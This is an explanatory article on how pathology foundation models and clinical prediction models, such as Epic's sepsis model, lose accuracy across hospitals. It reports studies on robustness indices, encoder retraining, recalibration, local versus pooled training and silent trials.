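De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the index as a ratio:

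index = neighbours of the same class / neighbours from the same centre

Here it is (4 + 2) / (4 + 3), or 0.86. A value of 1 means that class and centre have equal influence. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, use a different formula, which ignores neighbours that match the tile in both respects or in neither:

index = same class, other centre / (same class, other centre + other class, same centre)

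This gives 2 / (2 + 3), or 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1 where equal influence is 0.5. Both versions add up the counts over all tiles before dividing.

For the same set of neighbours, the two versions always agree on whether class or centre has more influence, because the four tumour tiles from hospital A count equally on both sides of the first ratio. But their scores are not comparable. A score of 0.88 on the first scale means that centre has more influence than class, while on the second scale none of the 20 models in Kömen and colleagues' study scored that high.

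### Ten models, then twenty

De Jong and colleagues tested ten public models on 2,000 tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection. The tiles came from five medical centres and five types of cancer, each in a different organ. With scores based on the 50 nearest neighbours, only Virchow2 exceeded 1, at 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and its successor, Phikon-v2, 0.74. Phikon-v2 was trained on more than ten times as many tiles as Phikon, so more data did not help in that case.

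Even when trained on Virchow2's features, a logistic regression identified the correct centre for 96% of tiles and the correct cancer for 79%. This comparison is a little unfair, because some tiles show too little tissue structure to reveal the organ, while every tile shows the stain.

De Jong and colleagues then examined the errors of a simple classifier that gives each tile the most common label among its neighbours. For each wrong answer, they checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. They used only breast and colon cancer, which had tiles from all five centres, so a fifth of these neighbours would have come from the tile's own centre by chance. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did, so the classifier was often matching tiles by laboratory instead of by tissue.

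A logistic regression could in principle give no weight to the numbers that encode the centre. De Jong and colleagues found that it tended to misclassify the same tiles that the neighbour method had misclassified because of their centre. This is weaker evidence, because tiles with little recognisable tissue would be hard for both methods to classify.

In the second, much larger study, Kömen and colleagues built a public benchmark, PathoROB, with 28 classes of tissue from 34 medical centres, and tested 20 models. Scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 on the 0-to-1 scale, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025). BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work, reports that the models' features identified the hospital with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one example, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile normal because it came from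 a hospital that the classifier had learned to associate with healthy tissue.

Some of the researchers work for Aignostics, a Berlin company that makes pathology models. De Jong did the first study after leaving another such company and before joining Aignostics. Aignostics and the Mayo Clinic have since released their own model, and *Atlas 2* (2026) presents it as the most robust available, using PathoROB as evidence. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the benchmark, but the data and code are public. Grisi and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center used them to test 20 encoders and also found that the centre a slide came from was easy to recover from every one.

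### Whether more pretraining helps

Larger training collections seem to help on average. Ebbert and Della Corte cite a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and the index among Kömen and colleagues' 20 models. Models trained on both images and text reports also did well.

Training on slides can make the problem better or worse. For comparison, Grisi and colleagues included DINOv2-B, a network trained on ordinary images rather than pathology slides. On Camelyon, a dataset of lymph node tiles from five Dutch centres, it scored 0.56, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology encoders. Compared with DINOv2-B, those encoders were all better at telling tumour from normal tissue, but many had gained even more information about the laboratory than about the disease.

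Adding parameters without better data appears to do little for robustness. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) altered the colour, sharpness and other properties of tiles and measured how robust classifiers built on 12 pathology models were to these changes. Robustness stopped improving beyond about 300 to 600 million parameters. Phikon-v2 was among the best models in this test, although it is near the bottom by the robustness index. An encoder that is robust to artificial changes may therefore still be sensitive to real differences between laboratories.

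### Correcting the colours or the features

Stain normalisation shifts a tile's colours towards those of a reference slide before the encoder processes it. This reduces differences in staining, but it does not directly address differences in scanner resolution or image compression, and it may remove colour that matters for the diagnosis.

Batch correction changes the features after they have been extracted from the tiles. A simple version subtracts each hospital's average from the features of its tiles. Suppose one feature is 1 for tumour and 0 for normal tissue, and hospital A's scanner adds 3 to it. If both hospitals supply half tumour and half normal tiles, the averages are 3.5 at A and 0.5 at B. Subtracting them gives 0.5 for tumour tiles and −0.5 for normal tiles at both hospitals, which removes the scanner's effect.

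If A supplied only tumours and B only normal tissue, the averages would be 4 and 0, and every tile would become 0. The correction would have removed the signal from the disease along with the signal from the scanner. Real hospitals fall somewhere in between, which is why de Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove the centre's influence afterwards without bias. Batch correction may also need slides from the new hospital to work there.

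Kömen and colleagues tried both stain normalisation and batch correction. Used with more robust encoders, these methods considerably reduced the risk of errors caused by differences between hospitals. But even combining the two corrections did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between centres.

### Retraining the encoder

The 2026 repairs change the encoder itself. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (July 2026) retrained ten models. All ten improved on PathoROB, and their mean index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The researchers work for Waiv (formerly Owkin Dx), a company that builds pathology AI for cancer care, and one of the ten models is Waiv's own.

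Phikon-v2 shows the change most clearly. Filiot and colleagues used software to sort the Camelyon tiles into clusters by their features alone, then measured how well the clusters matched the centres and the diagnoses. On their scale, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

| Clusters compared with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical centre | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Tumour or normal tissue | 0.00 | 0.67 |

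Before the retraining, slides from three centres that used the same type of scanner formed a single cluster, while slides from the other two, each with a different scanner, formed separate clusters. The scanner was therefore probably a large part of what the model recognised. None of the five centres had supplied slides for the retraining, so the improvement extended to laboratories that were not part of it.

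The repair worked less well in some cases. The original Phikon rose only from 0.01 to 0.24 on the Camelyon tiles, so the centre still had more influence than the disease. The reported 43% gain in performance on other tasks matches the average improvement in the models' summed ranks, but the underlying scores rose much less. Across 63 tasks on whole slides, such as predicting mutations or survival, the average score rose from 54.9 to 56.6 out of 100.

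Waiv released two of the retrained models but did not explain how it made them. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), a November study, notes that as of September the July paper had no methods section or training code. The November study publishes its own method and code. Its contact address is at Sophont, the company behind one of the seven models retrained in the study.

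The method uses the 91 versions of the PLISM slide, or rather the 50 that remain after setting aside two scanners and three stains for testing. At each step, software picks two versions and 900 places in the tissue. The encoder receives a tile from one version and has to find the same place among the 900 tiles from the other. Leaving aside an extra weighting for similar tissue, the loss for each tile is

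loss = −log[e^(s₁/0.07) / (e^(s₁/0.07) + e^(s₂/0.07) + … + e^(s₉₀₀/0.07))]

Here s₁ is the similarity between the tile and its true match, and the other values are its similarities to the 899 wrong tiles. If the true match has a similarity of 0.9 and every wrong tile 0.5, the loss is 1.4. Raising the true match to 1.0 lowers the loss to 0.5. Recognising the stain or scanner does not help, because all 900 candidates share them. The lists of numbers are also scaled to a fixed length, so recording the stain leaves less room for what distinguishes one piece of tissue from another.

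The training changes only added sets of weights, less than 5% of the encoder's size. The best results came after 100 to 200 steps. The index rose for all seven models. Five of them were also in the July study, and the two methods gave them almost the same scores.

| Model | Before | After, July study | After, November study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
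| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The similar results from two separate teams are encouraging. The November scores are slightly inflated, though, because the researchers used the index to choose which stage of training to keep. The levelling off near 0.9 could mean that some of the laboratory's trace is very hard to remove. It could also be a limit of the index, since a few tumour tiles may look more like normal tissue than like other tumours.

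Other measures in the November study changed less, and some got worse. Across 38 classification tasks, the average AUROC rose by 0.009 to 0.038, depending on the model. Calibration got worse for four of the seven models. On one set of TCGA tiles, accuracy fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. The study doesn't show whether the encoders lost a shortcut that had inflated their scores on those tiles or lost real information about the tissue.

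### What the index misses

The index effectively scores each model on a different set of tiles, which weakens all these comparisons. A tile counts only if at least one of its nearest neighbours matches it in class or in centre but not in both. Grisi and colleagues found that only 10% to 46% of the Camelyon tiles counted, depending on the model.

They propose a measure that covers every tile. For each one, they find the five nearest tiles of the same class from other centres, at an average distance d₁, and the five nearest of another class from the same centre, at an average distance d₂. Then

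margin = (d₂ − d₁) / (d₂ + d₁)

A tile has a negative margin when it is closer to tiles from the same laboratory than to tiles with the same disease. The new measure barely changed the ranking of models, but it shows how many tiles are at risk for each model. Virchow2 tied for the highest median margin, yet its margin was zero or negative for 13% of the Camelyon tiles, compared with 99% for Hibou-L. Grisi and colleagues measured the encoders as originally released, so these figures do not show how many such tiles remain after retraining.

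Grisi and colleagues tested whether the margin predicts reliance on shortcuts by training classifiers on sets of tiles in which the centre predicted the diagnosis more and more strongly. Encoders with higher margins lost less accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.88 to 0.93 on tiles from the training centres and 0.64 to 0.85 on tiles from other centres. A high margin therefore indicates some protection against shortcuts, but it predicts accuracy less reliably at a new centre, where other things also change.

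Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven encoders on nine prostate biopsy slides, all from one Dutch hospital, by training classifiers to grade the tissue. HistoEncoder, which was trained only on prostate tissue, recorded the identity of the slide most strongly, yet it was the most accurate on slides left out of the training, at 60%. Virchow2, the only model to score above 1 in de Jong and colleagues' study, was 47% accurate, the joint lowest. Nine slides are too few to rank the encoders, but an encoder clearly needs to recognise the disease as well as ignore the laboratory.

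Neither repair study tested a diagnostic model on patients at a new hospital. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index does not directly measure how much a change of laboratory affects a model built for a specific task, and the November study states that none of its evidence measures diagnostic accuracy. Such a test would also need to check calibration. The November study cites an experiment in which researchers scanned the same slides on different machines. The AUROC stayed largely stable, but the predicted risks shifted, so a change of scanner alone could move a patient across a treatment threshold.

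## Adjusting or retraining a model for the new hospital

Retraining a slide encoder, as in the 2026 repairs, changes the part of the model that turns an image into numbers. Many hospitals can start with a much smaller repair. The smallest repairs change only how staff read the model's scores. Larger ones change the model's coefficients or replace it with a model trained at many hospitals. Larger repairs can correct more kinds of error, but they usually need more data.

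### A new threshold

A hospital can move the threshold without access to the model's formula. It needs only the scores and outcomes of some of its own patients.

Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, tested adjustment and retraining on neural networks that screen emergency patients for covid-19. They trained one network at each of four groups of English hospitals and aimed for a sensitivity of 85%. They ran each network at the other three groups in three ways: unchanged, with a threshold chosen on local patients, and after further training on local records. The table gives the average for the imported networks, and the last column gives the result for a network trained only on local records.

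| Hospitals | Sensitivity, unchanged | Sensitivity, new threshold | AUROC, either way | AUROC, further training | AUROC, local only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 76% | 80% | 0.866 | 0.873 | 0.878 |
| Portsmouth | 67% | 79% | 0.869 | 0.889 | 0.902 |
| Birmingham | 71% | 88% | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.893 |
| Bedfordshire | 86% | 86% | 0.915 | 0.925 | 0.902 |

The new threshold raised sensitivity by up to 17 percentage points but left the AUROC the same, because the patients kept the same scores and so the same order. Changing the threshold can only trade missed cases against false alerts. Further training changed the order but raised the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02.

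The amount of data needed depends on the number of patients with the disease. If a hospital estimates a sensitivity of 60% from 100 sepsis cases, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. With 25 cases, it is about 19 points. If 2% of patients develop sepsis, the hospital needs data from 5,000 stays to get 100 cases.

### A new intercept, or an intercept and slope

If a model's predicted odds are all too high or too low by the same factor, the hospital can correct the predicted risks by changing only the intercept, α, so that the predicted number of cases matches the actual number. The other coefficients stay the same. A new threshold alone would leave the predicted risks unchanged. The radiation pneumonitis model needed little more than a new intercept because its calibration slope was already close to 1.

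If the predictions are also too extreme, the hospital needs a new slope as well. It runs the same small regression that measures the calibration slope, and uses the result to convert each prediction:

new log-odds = a + b × (old log-odds)

At the invented hospital B, a is −1.1 and b is 0.5. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% has log-odds of −2.2. Multiplying by b gives −1.1, and adding a gives −2.2 again, so this prediction stays at 10%. The table compares this repair with changing only the intercept, which shifts the log-odds by −0.86 for these patients.

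| Original prediction | Patients | Actual rate at B | New intercept only | New intercept and slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 10% | 4.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 20 | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| 90% | 10 | 50% | 79% | 50% |

Both repaired models predict the correct total of 17 cases, so a hospital that checked only the total would not notice a difference between them. But changing only the intercept makes the model wrong about the 70 low-risk patients, the one group it had predicted correctly. It now predicts about three cases among them, when there are actually seven.

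Neither repair changes the AUROC, which stays at 0.69, because the conversion keeps patients in the same order as long as b is positive. But the conversion does change which patients trigger an alert. If hospital B keeps its threshold at 50%, the system now flags 10 patients instead of 30 and catches five of the 17 cases instead of 10. A hospital that recalibrates a model therefore also has to reconsider its threshold.

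These repairs need fairly little data because they estimate only one or two numbers. When the outcome is rare, the standard error of the intercept is about 1/√n, where n is the number of cases (patients with the outcome). With 100 cases, the corrected odds are accurate to within about 20%. The standard error of the slope is about 1/(s√n), where s is the spread of the predicted log-odds. With 100 cases and a spread of 1.2, the slope is accurate to within about 0.16. If the patients are more alike and the spread is 0.6, the margin doubles, and the hospital needs four times as many cases for the same precision.

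*Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Rectal Cancer* (2026) shows that a model may still be of limited use after its predicted risks are corrected. It tests a published model that predicts whether treatment will leave no detectable cancer in the tissue that surgeons remove. Of 348 patients, 73 had this outcome. Recalibration with an intercept of −1.35 and a slope of 0.57 brought the predictions into line with the outcomes, but narrowed their range to about 12–31%. By the same equation, the original predictions must have ranged from about 24% to 72%. The AUROC was 0.62 before and after, so the model was still little help in identifying which patients would respond.

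### Refitting on local patients

To improve the ranking, a hospital has to change how the model weighs its inputs. It can re-estimate all the coefficients from its own patients, but this does not always help. In the rectal cancer study, refitting the model with the same six inputs gave an AUROC of 0.60 after correction for overfitting, no better than the imported model. With 73 cases, the new coefficients were imprecise, and the inputs may carry little information about these patients.

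Small hospitals can limit the damage from imprecise coefficients by keeping them close to the original ones. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, choose the coefficients β that minimise

(squared errors in local patients) + α × (squared distance between β and the original coefficients)

Here α sets how much to trust the original model, and is not the intercept. Suppose a model has one standardised input, whose coefficient is 1.0 in the original model and 0.4 in the local data, and α is 100. The refitted coefficient moves gradually towards the local value as local patients are added. It is 0.88 with 25 patients, 0.70 with 100, and 0.45 with 1,000.

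Londschien and colleagues tested such methods on about 400,000 patients from nine intensive care databases in the United States, Europe and China. They report that a hospital does best to use the outside model unchanged when it has very few local patients, to refit that model when it has more, and to train its own model on local data alone when it has a great many. The thresholds depend on how unusual the hospital is. At a Chinese children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients predicted creatinine a day ahead as well as one trained on about 300,000 patients, mostly adults, from elsewhere.

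Retraining produced the largest gain in a model that had performed no better than chance at the new hospital. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* (2026) reports on a neural network that predicts death in intensive care and was moved from Boston to Amsterdam. Its AUROC was 0.489 without retraining and 0.974 after it. Retraining only the final layers gave 0.926, so the layers that process changes over time also needed retraining.

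The 0.974 makes the model look better than it is, because the test used data from shortly before death or discharge, when dying patients are easy to recognise. The 0.489 is surprisingly bad for the same reason, since even a crude model should beat guessing on such a task. The model may have failed because the two databases recorded the inputs differently, which could have been corrected directly.

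### Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model

Epic built refitting into version 2 of its sepsis model. It also replaced version 1's regression formula with gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees built in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The model's 66 inputs, which Epic selected from 900 candidates, include vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses, nursing assessments, medicines and procedures.

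Epic developed version 2 of its sepsis model with data from three health systems, and it keeps the model's structure, inputs and settings the same at every hospital. A hospital that localises the model links each input to its own records and trains the model on its own past patients. The 250,000 encounters that Mass General Brigham used would have included about 7,000 sepsis cases, based on the rate that Dutta and colleagues later measured there. A hospital with 10,000 encounters a year would have about 300 cases a year at the same rate.

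Hospitals have been slow to switch to version 2. In May 2025, Epic counted 125 organisations using version 1 and 78 using version 2. By August, the organisations using version 2 had 731 hospitals between them, but more organisations still used version 1.

In the largest test of version 2, Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had all localised the model. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and PPV from 13% to 26%, and the thresholds that gave 60% sensitivity also varied widely.

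| Health system | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Sepsis cases left out by the first-hour rule | Sensitivity if those cases count as missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 15% | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 48% |

Local training did not make the model's scores comparable across hospitals. With Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of the cases at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three systems. Hospitals therefore still need to set their own threshold after retraining the model. They also still need to recalibrate it, because Dutta and colleagues found that calibration was relatively poor even after local training.

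The first-hour rule leaves out patients who became septic within an hour and had no blood count yet. No model could have given these patients much warning, but they are still part of a hospital's caseload, so the system will catch fewer than 60% of all its sepsis cases. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is closer to what a hospital would experience.

### How much of the gain is real

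Comparing version 2's AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 with the 0.63 that version 1 had in the 2021 Michigan test exaggerates the improvement. Wong and colleagues also ran version 1 in the background on the same patients, and its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, although its coefficients had not changed since 2021. Its higher scores must come from the patients, the hospitals, the definition of sepsis or the method of testing, and all of these would have helped version 2 as well.

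Version 2 still did better at every site. The low ends of the two ranges differ by 0.17 and the high ends by 0.08. Dutta and colleagues cite a similar gap of 0.13 from Currey and Tarabichi's test in one emergency department.

The four-system test may have favoured version 2 because staff saw its alerts, while version 1 ran silently. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so an alert can make a patient more likely to be counted as a sepsis case, which then looks like a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier ones, which suggests that this effect was small.

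### Whether localisation caused it

Epic changed the algorithm, label, inputs and training data between versions, so comparing the two cannot show which change mattered. The new label and inputs probably contributed. When Wong and colleagues counted only the scores from before a doctor ordered antibiotics, lactate or cultures, version 2's AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. In the study by Kamran and colleagues, version 1 dropped from 0.62 to 0.47 under a similar restriction. Retraining version 1 on local billing codes and antibiotic orders would not have removed that weakness.

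The result from Tufts also counts against giving localisation most of the credit. Tuttle and colleagues ran version 2 without it and measured an AUROC of 0.86 per stay, in the middle of the range for the four localised systems. They still expect local training would have improved their result. The comparison cannot rule this out, because the localised systems differed from each other by as much as 0.10, which could easily hide a gain of 0.03 or 0.05.

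None of these studies compared the two forms of version 2 on the same patients. A hospital could do so by calculating both scores silently for a few months, as the four systems did with version 1.

### Local or pooled training

*Exploring the limits of localization* (Cao, Balczewski and colleagues, 2026) directly compares training at one hospital with training on many. The models predicted kidney injury after heart surgery, and the training data covered 43,926 operations at 23 US hospitals. The researchers question the trend towards a separate model for each hospital. The senior researcher, Karandeep Singh, also criticised version 1 in 2021.

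The researchers trained the pooled model on the combined records of all the training hospitals. They also averaged the predictions of all the hospitals' own models, an approach that lets hospitals share models instead of patient records. They tested each approach on later operations.

| Training | AUROC, any kidney injury | AUROC, stage 3 injury |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital alone | 0.770 | 0.821 |
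| Simple average of the hospitals' models | 0.829 | 0.838 |
| Pooled records | 0.856 | 0.911 |

The overall figure for local models may be too low, because it compares patients scored by different models, and a score of 30% from one model may mean the same as 40% from another. But a local model was not the best choice at any individual hospital either, although the difference was small at the largest. Five of the 23 hospitals had too few cases to train a local model, and the pooled model's AUROC was above 0.80 at four of these.

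The pooled model also worked at four hospitals that had supplied no training data, with an AUROC of 0.882 for any kidney injury. Training on data from four hospitals instead of one gave about half the improvement gained by training on 23.

These results do not settle the question for Epic's model. The local models had to learn the effects of 426 inputs from an average of about 1,900 operations per hospital, so they were bound to perform poorly. Mass General Brigham had over 100 times as many encounters and far fewer inputs. Cao and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply where a hospital can collect much more data. They also trained the local models from scratch and did not test retraining a pooled model on each hospital's patients.

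*Multicenter comparative analysis of local and aggregated data training strategies* (2024), a study of covid-19 outcomes, found nearly the opposite. Local training was best in 30 of 42 comparisons, which covered three outcomes at 14 hospitals. This evidence is weaker than 42 independent comparisons would provide, because hospitals where local training was best for predicting death also did best with it for the other two outcomes. Local training was never best at three small hospitals, with 47, 73 and 91 patients. Both studies found that hospitals with less data gain more from other hospitals' data.

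Training a model on pooled records from a few hospitals does not guarantee that it will perform well at another. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (2025) describes a Dutch model trained on records from two hospitals. It matched the local models at both, with AUROCs of 0.709 and 0.740. At a third hospital, its AUROC was 0.711, compared with 0.697 and 0.705 for models trained on records from just one of the first two hospitals and 0.765 for a model trained at the third.

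### Several intensive care databases

The best evidence on multi-hospital training comes from intensive care, because several large intensive care databases are open to researchers. In an early study, *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann (2018) trained one model across many US hospitals and found that it transferred well to others, even compared with models retrained on each hospital's own data. But all the hospitals contributed to the same database, eICU, which may have made them look more alike than hospitals usually do.

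Moving a model between databases is harder. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues applied a sepsis model from one Boston hospital to 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin without retraining it. The AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.67. The Berlin records had no data on cultures, so the researchers identified infections from antibiotics alone, and this change in labeling may explain some of the drop. The model also used which measurements were missing as an input, and that pattern depends on local practice.

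Moor and colleagues (2023) found that sepsis models lose accuracy between intensive care databases, especially from Europe to the United States, and that combining the predictions of several models reduces the loss. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) extended this work to death and kidney injury, using 311,400 stays from one Dutch, one Swiss and two American databases. Models trained on one database lost up to 0.21 of AUROC when tested on another. Models trained on three databases and tested on the fourth usually did about as well as the best of the three single-database models, with some exceptions for kidney injury.

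A hospital choosing a model from elsewhere does not know in advance which source will suit it, and pooling data from several sources mostly removes the need to guess. But the pooled models often predicted risks that were too high. Death rates ranged from 5.5% in one database to 15.8% in another, so no single intercept could suit them all. A hospital that adopts a pooled model will probably need to recalibrate it.

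Rockenschaub and colleagues also explain why a model can keep a steady AUROC at a new hospital and still perform worse than a model trained there. A sepsis model trained on eICU data had an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU patients and 0.769 on patients from the Boston database, an apparent small gain. But a model trained on Boston data reached 0.824 on the same Boston patients, 0.055 higher than the imported model. Rockenschaub and colleagues recommend training a local model for comparison whenever there are enough patients, even if the hospital plans to use the imported one.

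Newer projects pool more data and use larger networks. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* (2025) presents ICareFM, which its developers trained on a very large harmonised dataset to avoid extensive adaptation at each new site. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) reports that a network trained on pooled records and then retrained to predict death on a new database did better than networks trained only on that database. The advantage was greatest when the new database had fewer than 5,000 examples.

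Local records remain more valuable per patient than outside ones. Londschien and colleagues cite a rule that Burger and others found while developing an intensive care foundation model. Under this rule, quadrupling the outside data helps about as much as doubling the local data. By that rule, a hospital with 1,000 patients of its own could get about the same gain by collecting 1,000 more or by quadrupling its outside data.

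### Algorithms meant to ignore the hospital

Ordinary training on pooled records minimises the average error, so the model may still rely on patterns that hold at only some of the hospitals. Domain generalisation methods change the training to discourage this. One of them, VREx, minimises

average loss across hospitals + λ × (variance of the loss between hospitals)

Suppose one model has a loss of 0.20 at one hospital and 0.36 at another, while a second model has a loss of 0.30 at both. Ordinary training would select the first model because its average loss is lower, at 0.28. With λ set to 10, VREx adds a variance penalty of 0.064, which raises the first model's total to 0.344, so it would select the second. The rationale is that a model with equal errors at every hospital may rely on relationships that hold at every hospital. But the errors may differ because outcomes are harder to predict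 for one hospital's patients, in which case the method reduces accuracy without helping the model work at new hospitals.

Rockenschaub and colleagues compared five such methods with ordinary pooled training. VREx was erratic, as the results for kidney injury show. GroupDRO, the other method in the table, gives extra weight during training to the hospitals where the model does worst.

| Database left out of training | Ordinary training | VREx | GroupDRO |
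|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.856 | 0.802 | 0.856 |
| Switzerland (HiRID) | 0.683 | 0.754 | 0.686 |
| United States (eICU) | 0.804 | 0.656 | 0.815 |
| Boston (MIMIC-IV) | 0.835 | 0.746 | 0.833 |

VREx had the largest gain in the study, in Switzerland, but large losses everywhere else. GroupDRO was never significantly worse than ordinary training, but significantly better in only two of 12 comparisons across the three outcomes. No method was consistently better. Rockenschaub and colleagues acknowledge that three training databases may be too few for an algorithm to learn which relationships are stable.

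Londschien and colleagues had more databases and slightly better results with anchor regression. Their example of an unstable relationship is a drug that raises blood pressure. Its effect on the body should be the same everywhere. But doctors give it to very ill patients, so it also goes with a higher risk of death, and the strength of that link depends on how readily a hospital prescribes it. Anchor regression minimises this sum over the training hospitals:

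squared errors + (γ − 1) × (number of patients) × (average error)²

When γ is 1, this is ordinary regression. A larger γ penalises a model that predicts too high at one hospital and too low at another, even if the errors cancel out overall.

A decision-tree version of the method reduced the squared error of creatinine predictions by about 1% at four of the nine databases and by about 3% at the Chinese children's hospital. To judge whether such small gains matter, the researchers calculated how many of its own patients a hospital would need to train an equally good model. In the best cases, anchor regression roughly doubled that number.

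A hospital might not get the full benefit, because those gains depend on choosing a good value of γ. Researchers usually choose γ by leaving out each training database in turn and seeing which value works best on it. This typically gave values between 1 and 4, which Londschien and colleagues consider too small for the most unusual hospitals, where the method could help most. Outcomes from the new hospital would help to choose a better value, but a hospital with that data could also refit the model.

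## Who tests a model before it is used on patients

The only direct way to learn whether a model works at a hospital is to compare its scores with what happened to that hospital's own patients. The hospital also needs this comparison before it can recalibrate or retrain the model. No US federal rule requires a hospital to make the comparison before it starts using a model, and Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly install sepsis prediction tools without making it.

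### What the vendor hands over

Epic gives its customers the full account of how it developed version 2 of its sepsis model, according to Dutta and colleagues. Outside researchers may have to ask the company. Wong and colleagues report Epic's own accuracy figures for version 2, an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites, citing a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from the company in February 2025. Such figures are hard to interpret without knowing how the testers defined sepsis and which scores they counted.

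A hospital can measure a model's accuracy without knowing its formula, as long as it has the scores, the time of each score and the patients' outcomes. It can also learn something about how the model works by entering an imaginary patient in a test copy of the software and changing one input at a time. If adding an order for antibiotics raises the score while every measurement stays the same, the score partly reflects the doctor's judgment.

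But the hospital depends on the vendor to learn how the developer defined the outcome, which patients the model was trained on, and how widely predicted risks varied among those patients, because probing the model can't reveal these. The method of Debray and colleagues uses the spread of predicted risks to distinguish a change in patients from a fault in the model.

Since January 2025, a federal rule has required some of this disclosure. Makers of certified record software who supply a predictive tool must give users 31 "source attributes", a list often called a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the list as covering who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performs, and the plans for maintaining it.

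The list has gaps. Vendors may state that some items, including the results of external validation, are not available. For a tool from another company, the maker of the record software only has to provide a place for the hospital to enter the details. The list also has no separate item for the definition of the outcome, so a vendor could complete the whole card without mentioning that its model defined sepsis by a billing code. That definition was one of the main faults of version 1.

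### A silent trial, step by step

In a silent trial, the software scores current patients but staff do not see the scores. Dutta and colleagues ran a silent trial of version 2 at Mass General Brigham before the health system considered using the model on patients.

The team first linked each of the model's inputs to a field in the local records. If a patient had no entry for oxygen delivery, the team assumed the patient was breathing room air. They left other blanks as they were because the model can handle missing values. They then trained the model on encounters from January to May 2023.

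Next they turned on the scoring, which ran until the end of August 2024. The software stored each score in the record, and nobody changed the model during this time.

Running the model live is a harder test than replaying old records. Suppose a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure at noon but enters it at two o'clock. In a replay that sorts measurements by the time they were taken, the model receives the reading at noon. On the ward, it would not receive the reading until two.

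When the period ended, the team extracted the data and wrote queries to find the patients who met each definition of sepsis. They checked the queries against only 35 randomly chosen patient records. Even if the queries were right about all 35, they could still be wrong about as many as 8% of patients.

They could compare scores with outcomes only after that. They looked at thresholds that caught at least 80% of cases, kept PPV at 15% or more, or balanced sensitivity and specificity. They also calculated the AUROC for each week of the trial and found no sign that accuracy drifted.

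Under Sepsis-3, the average calibration error, meaning the gap between predicted and observed risk, was 5 percentage points. Only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis, so the average error was larger than the overall risk of sepsis.

The check for bias is also easy to misread. The AUROC was 0.90 for women and 0.88 for men, and 0.92 for Black patients compared with 0.88 for White patients. The higher figure for Black patients does not show that the model serves them better. Sepsis was less common among them (2.1% compared with 3.3%), and if more of them came to the emergency department with minor problems, their sepsis cases would have been easier to distinguish from the rest. It is more useful to compare groups at the threshold the hospital plans to use, measuring what share of each group's sepsis cases the system catches and whether the same score carries the same risk.

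One advantage of a silent trial over any test after launch is that the alerts cannot affect outcomes, because staff do not see them. A silent trial therefore cannot show whether nurses would respond to the alerts or whether patients would do better. Answering those questions requires a trial in which staff see the alerts.

### How many hospitals check

*Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey of hospital information technology, which 2,425 hospitals answered. It found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those used models from the company that supplied their record software. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias.

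About a quarter of all US hospitals were using predictive models without having checked their accuracy locally. Hospitals were more likely to have checked accuracy locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models. Hospitals that build models already employ people who can test them, while a hospital that buys a model because it lacks such staff will also have difficulty discovering that the model does not work.

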